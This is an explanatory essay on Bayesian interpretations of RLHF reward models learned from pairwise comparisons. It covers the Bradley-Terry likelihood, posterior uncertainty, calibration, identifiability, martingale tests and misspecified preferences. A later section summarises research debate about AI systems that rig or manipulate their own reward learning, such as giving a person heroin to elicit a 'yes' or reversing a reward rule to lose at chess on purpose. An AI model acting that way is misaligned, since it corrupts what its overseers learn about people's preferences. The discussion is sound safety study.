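# Reward models learned from preference comparisons: Bayesian interpretation, active learning and generalisation

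## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what a posterior over rewards would be

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response to a prompt a single score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the response people choose tends to get the higher score. They then use the scores to train or steer another model, usually a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised its present form on simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it the central method for fine-tuning the best language models.

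Labellers' choices are noisy and few relative to everything a language model might write, so many different scoring functions fit them almost equally well. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with a posterior distribution, which gives each candidate function a probability given the data. A reward model resembles a posterior in that it condenses evidence about what people prefer. Whether it is one in any exact sense depends on how the choices are turned into a trained network.

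### Why people compare outputs

An engineer who wants a robot to scramble an egg could try to write a reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simple function of this kind often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. People can't demonstrate a task they can't perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very unhuman shape. Having a person reward every step would take too much of their time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With language models, the problem is more that tone, politeness and safety have no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert's textbook of the same name extends the point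 to AI labellers, which many teams now use in place of people.

A labeller could instead score each response out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. On the simulated robots, fitting comparisons also worked much better than fitting scores, even when a program supplied the true scores. This is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes exact values hard to fit. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games.

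*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence on the human side. It reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The study then converted the numbers into comparisons so that errors could be counted the same way for both groups. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, but the margins varied widely. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for giving numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For the quality of advertising taglines, the error rates were 29% and 31%, where "error" means disagreement among workers, since there is no right answer.

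This is surprising because a list of scores already contains every comparison between its items. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The advantage is limited because each comparison yields at most one bit of information. In their theoretical analysis, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as answers accumulate, so comparisons give a lower error only when their noise is low enough.

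Comparison labels are noisy even when labellers are well supervised. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so another competent judge would have chosen differently on about a quarter of pairs. The labels are also only relative. As Lambert notes, a label marks one answer as better even if both are wrong.

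### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF on language models usually begins with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries from several sources, including the current model and the original human writers. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the summarising model to score highly on it. In reinforcement learning, the summarising model is called a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action or response in each situation.

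Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the labeller chose, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

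Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to make the $n$ recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the network scores both responses equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen response higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response lower by 1. The largest additions therefore come from comparisons where the network scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. The network is typically a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that returns a single number.

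The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Comparisons, however many, therefore give no direct evidence about how good a response is on an absolute scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that no unique reward function fits the data best unless someone fixes the reward of one reference response. Developers set the offset by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

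The last step trains the policy $\pi$ against the learned reward. The usual objective, in the notation of Liu and colleagues, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model from which reward training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number $\tau > 0$ sets the size of the penalty for differing from the reference policy. A response that is ten times as likely under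 the trained policy as under the reference policy adds a penalty of $2.3\,\tau$. The policy that solves this problem also has a Bayesian interpretation, which is separate from the one discussed here.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats optimisation under this constraint as one of the three parts of RLHF, along with collecting preferences and training the reward model. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate. But the second reason for the penalty implies that scores deserve less trust on text far from the comparisons, and the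 score itself doesn't show how much less.

### Bayes' rule over reward functions

A Bayesian would treat the reward function as the unknown and spread belief over many candidates. Call the set of recorded choices $D$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D\mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The prior $p(r)$ is the belief about each reward function before the data. The likelihood $p(D\mid r)$ is the probability of the recorded choices if $r$ were the true reward; the product form assumes that the choices are independent given $r$. The posterior $p(r\mid D)$ combines the two, and $p(D)$ scales it so that the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood equals $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss from above, so ordinary training looks for the reward function with the highest likelihood and returns it as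 a point estimate. Bayes' rule instead keeps every reward function, weighted by its posterior probability.

Roboticists have done almost exactly this. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior over the weights of a reward function, updates it after every comparison with a sigmoid likelihood, and samples from the result with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to write down. *APReL* (2021), a software library for similar problems, can build its prior from demonstrations and then update it with comparisons. The reward functions in such work are small. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), similar Bayesian methods for the related problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations have typically been used with only a handful of hand-made features. In a language model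 such as Mistral 7B, the last layer of features alone has 4,096 dimensions.

To see what the posterior adds, suppose the only unknown is the gap in reward between responses A and B. The gap is −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third, and labellers have chosen A in all three comparisons.

| Gap $r(A)-r(B)$ | Prior | Probability of choosing A once | Likelihood of three choices of A | Posterior |
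|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.391 | 0.73 |

Dividing each likelihood by the sum of the likelihoods, 0.535, gives the last column. (That 0.73 appears twice in the bottom row is a coincidence.) The best single gap is 1, and it predicts A next time with probability 0.73. The posterior predictive probability averages the predictions for all the gaps, weighted by the posterior: 0.04 × 0.27 + 0.23 × 0.50 + 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.66. It is lower because, after three choices, A and B could still be equally good. Limiting the gap to these three values is itself a strong prior assumption. If the gap could take any value, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, and the best fit to three out of three would be an infinite preference for A.

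That 0.66 reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, here about which gap is right, is the part that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels that more data would not remove. Even if the gap were known to be 1, a labeller would pick B about a quarter of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, separates the two by splitting the variance of the next label. In the example, the total variance is 0.224. The epistemic part, which comes from the spread of the three predictions around their average, is about 0.015, down from 0.036 before any choices. The remaining 0.209 is aleatoric. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, only the choices are random, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

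A single probability cannot distinguish noise in the labels from uncertainty about the reward. Someone certain that A and B are equally good predicts that A will be preferred with probability 0.5, and so does someone who thinks the reward gap is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The second person would learn a good deal from another label, while the first would learn nothing.

### What a posterior would be for

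The oldest use of a posterior over rewards is choosing which comparisons to ask for. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection a critical bottleneck, and labelling a pair whose outcome is already clear does little to relieve it. Christiano and colleagues sent labellers the pairs for which predictions varied most across an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task. They describe this as a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have ranked pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer. Calculating that value requires beliefs about the possible answers and about what each would change.

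Caution about unfamiliar outputs matters more once the policy is being trained. Training moves the policy toward whatever scores highly, including text unlike anything in the comparisons, and a point estimate scores such text without indicating how uncertain the score is. This can lead to overoptimisation, in which the learned score rises while true quality falls. Under a posterior, the reward of a response C that nobody has compared with anything would keep the wide spread of the prior. *RewardUQ* describes methods that use such a spread, either by subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards or by leaving out uncertain samples.

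Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, describe a loop that selects a comparison, gets its label and updates the model until it is good enough. Disagreement among labellers is a poor signal of when to stop, because it may never go away. If labellers in the three-gap example go on to make twenty choices, fifteen of them for A, the epistemic part of the variance falls to about 0.003, while the aleatoric part is still 0.20. Labellers disagree about this pair as much as before, but more labels would add almost no information about it.

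### Three claims in one phrase

"A reward model is a posterior" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Calling a trained reward model a posterior over rewards would literally mean that it assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. A standard reward model returns only one score per response, and *RewardUQ* criticises it for leaving out the epistemic uncertainty that comes from finite data. The sigmoid converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one response is chosen over the other, assuming the network's reward is correct. This probability is easy to mistake for a degree of belief in the reward, but it doesn't depend on how much data supports the scores. If the network scores response A higher than B by 1, it gives A a probability of 0.73 whether it learned that gap from three labels or three thousand.

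A more modest reading treats the network as one reward function from the posterior, either its peak or a random draw. In the example, the peak is the gap of 1. For a real network, calling the result a peak requires a prior. That prior might come from the regulariser in Casper and colleagues' general form of the training loss, a term that penalises some settings of the weights whatever the labels are. Calling the result a random draw is harder to justify, because repeated training runs would have to match the posterior, which in the example means a gap of 1 in 73% of runs, 0 in 23% and −1 in 4%. Under either reading, a single network does not show how spread out the posterior is.

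The phrase can also mean that someone can build a posterior around a reward model, for example by putting a distribution over the weights of its last layer. This claim is more about the added posterior than the original network, and an experiment can test it by checking whether the posterior's spread is wide on the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong and narrow on those it gets right.

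## What one trained reward model is in Bayesian terms

### A peak without a width

A trained network is the peak of a posterior only if its training loss corresponds to a likelihood multiplied by a prior. For the cross-entropy loss $L(\theta)$, the likelihood is $e^{-nL}$, so the weights that minimise the loss are the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The prior comes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose that, before any data, belief about each weight is a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

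$$-\log p(\theta\mid D) = n\,L(\theta) + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $n$ turns the right side into $L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(2ns^2)$, plus a constant. This is the usual loss with weight decay, and its minimiser is the posterior mode. The prior can also be centred away from zero. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* penalise the distance of each network's weights from their starting values, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on those values.

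The correspondence is less exact in practice. A developer who keeps $\lambda$ fixed while collecting ten times as many labels cuts the variance of the implied prior to a tenth of its earlier value, even though a prior shouldn't depend on how much data arrives later. A training run that stops early may also not reach the mode.

Even an exact posterior mode does not show how wide the posterior is. Suppose labellers choose response A over B in three of four comparisons, or in 300 of 400. The table uses a flat prior over the reward gap between A and B.

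| | 3 of 4 choose A | 300 of 400 choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode of the gap | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Predicted probability of A next time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Posterior probability that the gap favours B | 0.125 | practically 0 |
| Prediction after one more choice of B | 0.60 | 0.748 |

A reward model that fits either dataset exactly gives a gap of 1.10. The gap doesn't show that one more label could move the prediction by 15 percentage points with one dataset and by 0.2 points with the other.

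The location of the peak also depends on which variable expresses the unknown. After four labels, the posterior over the gap peaks at 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing A. The same posterior peaks at 100% when written as a density over the chance of choosing A. Similarly, the most probable weights of a network may not give the most probable reward function.

### When the labels never conflict

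Language-model datasets often have only one label per pair, so a large network may be able to score every chosen response above the rejected one. Statisticians call such data separable. Multiplying all the scores by ten then keeps every ranking correct and lowers the loss. For a comparison with a score gap of 1, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. No finite scores minimise the total loss, so unregularised training would keep enlarging them for as long as it ran.

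*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the theory for a fixed list of items, each with its own free score, to Ford's 1957 work. In this setting, a finite best fit exists, and is unique up to a shared constant, if every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. The paper adds that standard results on classification with deep networks do not apply directly to reward models, because a reward model must pass both responses through one network and compare their scores.

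A prior keeps the estimated gap between two scores finite, but then largely determines its size. If labellers choose A three times out of three, a Gaussian prior on the gap with standard deviation 1 gives a posterior mode of 0.88, while a standard deviation of 3 gives 2.35. The predicted probability of A rises from 71% to 91% with the same labels. A large gap may therefore reflect weak regularisation or long training as much as a strong preference.

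### Why calibration is not enough

A reward model is calibrated if labellers choose A about 70% of the time on pairs where it predicts a 70% chance of A. *RewardUQ* measures departures from this by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the difference between predicted and observed frequencies. It counts every pair in both orders. A network that has learned nothing and gives every response the same score therefore gets a perfect result, because it always predicts 50% and A is the preferred response in exactly half the entries.

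The difference between "labellers split evenly" and "I do not know" appears only in predictions about several labels. Someone certain that labellers split evenly gives two choices of A in a row a probability of 0.25. Someone who thinks the reward gap is equally likely to be −1 or 1 gives 0.30, because the first choice of A would raise their probability for the next from 0.50 to 0.61. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the general point that epistemic uncertainty can be identified from predictions of whole sequences but not from predictions of a single next observation.

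Under a reward model with fixed weights, repeated labels on the same pair are independent. If the probability that a labeller chooses A is 0.5, the probability that two labels both choose A is 0.25, as it would be for someone certain of the reward. Interpreted as a posterior, the model therefore puts all its probability on one reward function. Some methods treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty, but *RewardUQ* notes that this measures uncertainty about which response a labeller will prefer, not about the reward.

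### What no comparison can reveal

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited labels. Only differences between scores matter, as Lambert's textbook notes, so labels carry no information about a constant $c$ added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. If someone initially believes that $c$ could be anything from −5 to 5, regardless of the differences between scores, a million comparisons won't change that belief.

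The constant $c$ doesn't affect the trained policy, since it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. But it can distort uncertainty estimates, because the spread of a single response's score includes uncertainty about $c$, while the spread of the difference between two responses' scores on the same prompt does not. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* set $c$ by convention, using a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

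The scale of the rewards has a similar problem. A more general choice rule is $P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably labellers follow the reward. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ changes no probability. Standard training sets $\beta = 1$, which defines one unit of reward as the gap at which labellers choose the better response 73% of the time. Careful labellers will therefore produce larger reward gaps than careless ones, even if both have the same preferences and hold them equally strongly. The scale affects the policy because doubling all rewards is equivalent to halving the KL penalty $\tau$.

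*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of feedback would leave undetermined about the reward, even if the feedback were unlimited. It considers tasks with a reward for each step. The return of a trajectory (a sequence of steps) is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a complete trajectory these additions cancel, apart from the value of $\Phi$ at the start.

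| Unlimited feedback | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps only |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some tasks everything about possible steps except the order of their rewards and which are zero; rewards of impossible steps |
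| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start; the scale; rewards of unreachable steps |

Noisy comparisons of fragments, which follow the choice rule above with a known $\beta$, reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the reward gaps must be 1 and 3. Labellers who never made mistakes would reveal only that A beats B and B beats C. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. It disappears if the real noise has a different, unknown form.

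Comparisons of language-model responses resemble the case in the row for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories. But labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so $\Phi$ can take a different starting value for each prompt, which is the free constant $c$ again. The comparisons also don't determine which sentence accounts for a response's score, because shaping can move reward from one sentence to another without changing the total.

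Such ambiguity matters only if it affects what someone does with the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback determine the optimal policy for the environment they came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance, because they give only the order of the rewards, and choosing between a safe option and a gamble also requires their sizes.

When several reward functions make the same predictions about the preference data, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities at their prior values, no matter how many labels are collected. A full posterior would include all of these functions, but a single trained network represents only one, and which one depends on its starting weights and regulariser.

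### Conservation of expected evidence

A posterior also has to change in a particular way. Before the next observation $z$ arrives, the average of the beliefs it might lead to must equal the present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid D)}\big[\,p(r\mid D,z)\,\big] = p(r\mid D)$$

This is called conservation of expected evidence, and a sequence of beliefs with this property is a martingale. After three choices of A out of four, the predicted probability of A is 0.75. It would rise to 0.80 after another A and fall to 0.60 after a B, so its expected value after the next choice is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. Someone who expects to predict 0.80 after either choice should already predict 0.80.

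Predicting from the posterior mode is enough to break the rule. For example, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 3 on the gap and a single choice of A, the mode is a gap of 1.56, which gives A a probability of 0.827. A second choice of A would raise this probability to 0.886, and a choice of B would return it to 0.5. The average of these two values, weighted by the model's own prediction, is 0.819, slightly below the current 0.827. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed as labels accumulate can also break the rule, because the implied prior changes.

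*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) notes that a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of the data, and examines when neural networks come close to this. A network trained on successive batches of comparisons generally ends up with different weights if the batches are reordered.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method with no prior can also pass. Predicting with the running frequency of A does, by the arithmetic just given. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) builds a method on this possibility. It replaces the usual prior and likelihood with only the requirement that predictions be coherent in roughly this sense, and obtains uncertainty by simulating future observations to see where the predictions settle.

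Falck and colleagues applied such tests to in-context learning, in which language models learn from examples in their prompt. In one experiment they gave each model 50 simulated coin flips, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model doing the same. Most models passed when generating 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent at 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The models are now old and the tasks artificial, but the tasks were simple enough that the correct Bayesian answer was available for comparison.

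In a more recent test with ordinary questions, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting with five answers sampled in the normal way removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning with a loss that penalises incoherence also reduced it. As Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge, stable averages are necessary for a martingale but do not prove one. The averages might have levelled off simply because the model was copying its earlier answers.

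He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared models' beliefs before and after reasoning about a question, and regressed the change in belief on the initial belief. The slope should be zero. Across forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, it was generally positive, so models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had first thought. On questions with known answers, accuracy was lower where the slope was steeper. A separate model estimated the beliefs from the text, which adds error, but random error in the initial belief would push the slope below zero, so it cannot explain a positive slope.

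None of these experiments retrained a reward model on new labels, so their results apply most directly to language models that judge responses after reading example comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) proposes a way to avoid such failures in transformers trained to imitate Bayesian predictions. Its method takes only the first prediction from the network and makes every later update with a separate rule that guarantees the martingale property.

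### Is there a fixed reward to learn?

Bayesian updating on a reward normally assumes that the reward existed before the labels. In a comment under his post *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) doubts that this describes how an AI would learn to separate acceptable from unacceptable worlds. In his view, the AI constructs its own concept from human examples, much as an image classifier constructs a boundary between cats and dogs. He writes that making such boundaries work well is "not well described in any Bayesian framework". He uses the term fuzziness for what would remain unclear even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains.

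Armstrong was answering Wei Dai, who worried that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal would waste vast resources on things people don't value. In other threads, about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah disagreed with Armstrong over the related claim that an AI which learns a reward while acting on it will manipulate what it learns. In CIRL, a person and an AI pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

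In comments on Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano argues that learning is unbiased if it conserves expected evidence whatever the AI does, and that this holds as long as the AI's actions don't affect the person's values. In the natural model, fixed preferences cause what people say. An AI with a wrong model of people might draw wrong conclusions, but it would see no benefit in manipulating people. Armstrong replied that such a model is hard to build and that most proposals don't meet the condition.

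In the same thread, Jessica Taylor illustrates the disagreement with an AI that thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin and assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time. A "yes" would raise its estimate to 73%, and a "no" would lower it to 14%. The AI expects a "yes" with 44% probability, so its average estimate after the answer is still 40%, and it has no reason to give the drug just to hear a "yes". But if the AI also has a more accurate model, which predicts that anyone given heroin will say "yes", it can expect to raise its estimate to 73% by giving the drug. This violates conservation of expected evidence.

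Taylor knew of nobody who advocated such a design. Armstrong denied that he meant this and argued that a single bad model is enough. If the AI assumes people are always rational, and knows they would ask for more heroin after being forced to take it, then a reward under which people like heroin once forced to take it fits everything they do.

RLHF has something like Taylor's two models. The reward model interprets labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, while the policy learns by trial and error what scores well. A policy cannot influence labels already collected, but if it has become persuasive and developers collect new comparisons of its outputs, it could shift the next reward model in ways the formula does not account for. This could happen without the policy aiming for it, since ordinary training does not reward it for later reward models' scores.

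In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalise the argument. They call a learning process unriggable if no policy can change the expected value of what the AI learns, which makes the expected reward function a martingale. They call it uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward, so that learning resembles Bayesian updating on a fact. In their example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent can still affect the answer.

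Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an AI will play White or Black at chess, and the AI normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Either way there is a 50% chance that it will end up wanting White to win, so the process passes the martingale test. The AI will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

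Rohin Shah argued in a comment on Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that an optimal policy in a CIRL game cannot rig its own learning, because a true reward exists by construction and the policy must therefore act as a Bayesian would. Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, and Shah then narrowed the claim, saying he had meant only that an optimal policy would not rig learning relative to a fixed prior. He agreed that updating on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe, and that a bad prior or update rule could still lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible when the prior concerns things the AI cannot influence.

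Both replies assume that a reward already exists, so they don't answer Armstrong's objection about constructed boundaries. De Finetti's theorem, which Falck and colleagues use, partly answers it. If someone's beliefs about an endless sequence of labels don't depend on the order of the labels, those beliefs can be written as a prior and posterior over some hidden quantity, whether or not it matches anything in the labellers' minds. A posterior over how labellers would judge more pairs of the same kind therefore doesn't require a true reward. Armstrong's objection still applies to outcomes that labellers could not judge at all, because there are no further labels to predict.

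## The likelihood: what a labeller's choice is assumed to reveal

In Bayes' rule, a label affects the posterior only through the likelihood. If the likelihood misdescribes how people choose, the posterior will be wrong even when the labels contain no recording errors. More labels will then make the posterior more certain without making it more accurate.

### What Bradley-Terry assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a simple model of how labellers choose. A labeller's impression of each response equals its reward plus a random error, and the labeller picks the response with the higher value. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probability is exactly the sigmoid of the reward gap.

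This interpretation requires every labeller to have the same reward function, errors to be independent, and the error rate to depend only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If the difference is 1, labellers pick the worse response 27% of the time, whether they are comparing haikus or ten-page proofs, and however expert or hurried they are. Other choice rules are derived from limits on how much information a labeller takes in.

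These assumptions rule out most patterns of choice. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, but Bradley-Terry describes all 45 with nine reward gaps. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. It also rules out cycles, in which labellers mostly choose A over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to labellers judging different pairs on different qualities, such as accuracy for one pair and tone for another.

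Preference data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even if no labeller's judgement produced it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider a developer who draws every preferred response from one generator and, independently, every rejected response from another. Bradley-Terry describes this data exactly. The best-fitting reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities of producing it, regardless of what anyone thinks of the response.

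### How a posterior becomes confident and wrong

More data helps when the choice model is right. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues study labellers who share a reward but make errors at different, known rates. They prove that the posterior converges to the true reward as random comparisons accumulate, provided the prior doesn't exclude it. On average, each label lowers the log-odds of a wrong reward against the true one by the KL divergence between the choice probabilities that the two rewards predict. If the true reward predicts that labellers choose A 73% of the time and a wrong reward predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11, so 100 labels typically cut the odds of the wrong reward by a factor of about 66,000.

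Under misspecification, no candidate reward predicts the choices correctly, but the candidate with the smallest divergence from the real choice probabilities still gains posterior probability relative to all the others. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior then concentrates near this candidate, under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that prior weight near the best candidate is not enough to guarantee this, so some further conditions are necessary.

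When no reward matches the labellers' choices exactly, the best fit depends on which pairs the developer sends them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry loss, up to a constant and a scale factor, is an average of the divergences between real and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often labellers see each pair. Minimising the loss therefore favours accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

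Suppose two groups of labellers agree about factual questions but want different things from feedback on a poem. Response A is a blunt critique, B is a gentle one and C is pure praise. Sixty per cent of labellers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone picks the response they like less in 10% of comparisons. The table compares the resulting choices with the best Bradley-Terry fit when labellers see all three pairs equally often.

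| Choice | Labellers | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58% | 44% |
| A over C | 58% | 72% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

No reward function reproduces the middle column. Given the rates for A over B and B over C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that labellers would choose A over C 93% of the time. The best-fitting rewards rank B above A, although most labellers prefer A to B. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that B has the higher reward is about 91% after 100 comparisons of each pair and practically 100% after 1,000. If labellers had compared only A and B, the posterior would have concentrated on A having the higher reward.

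The posterior assigns high probability to labellers choosing B over A, but they would actually choose A. B may well be the better response for a mixed audience, but that doesn't make the prediction correct. Measures of epistemic uncertainty would not reveal the error, because the posterior is narrow and the members of a well-trained ensemble would converge on the same ranking. The model's overall accuracy might also be high, because it is still right about factual questions.

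### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions they were following or a passing mood. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that labellers choose a response over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a network that can represent any scores and a penalty on large scores.

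In the poem example, A wins 58% of its comparisons, B wins 66% and C wins 26%, so B comes first. Under Borda count, an old voting rule, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the labellers who like blunt critiques pretended to prefer praise to gentle criticism, B's win rate would fall to 42% and A would come first.

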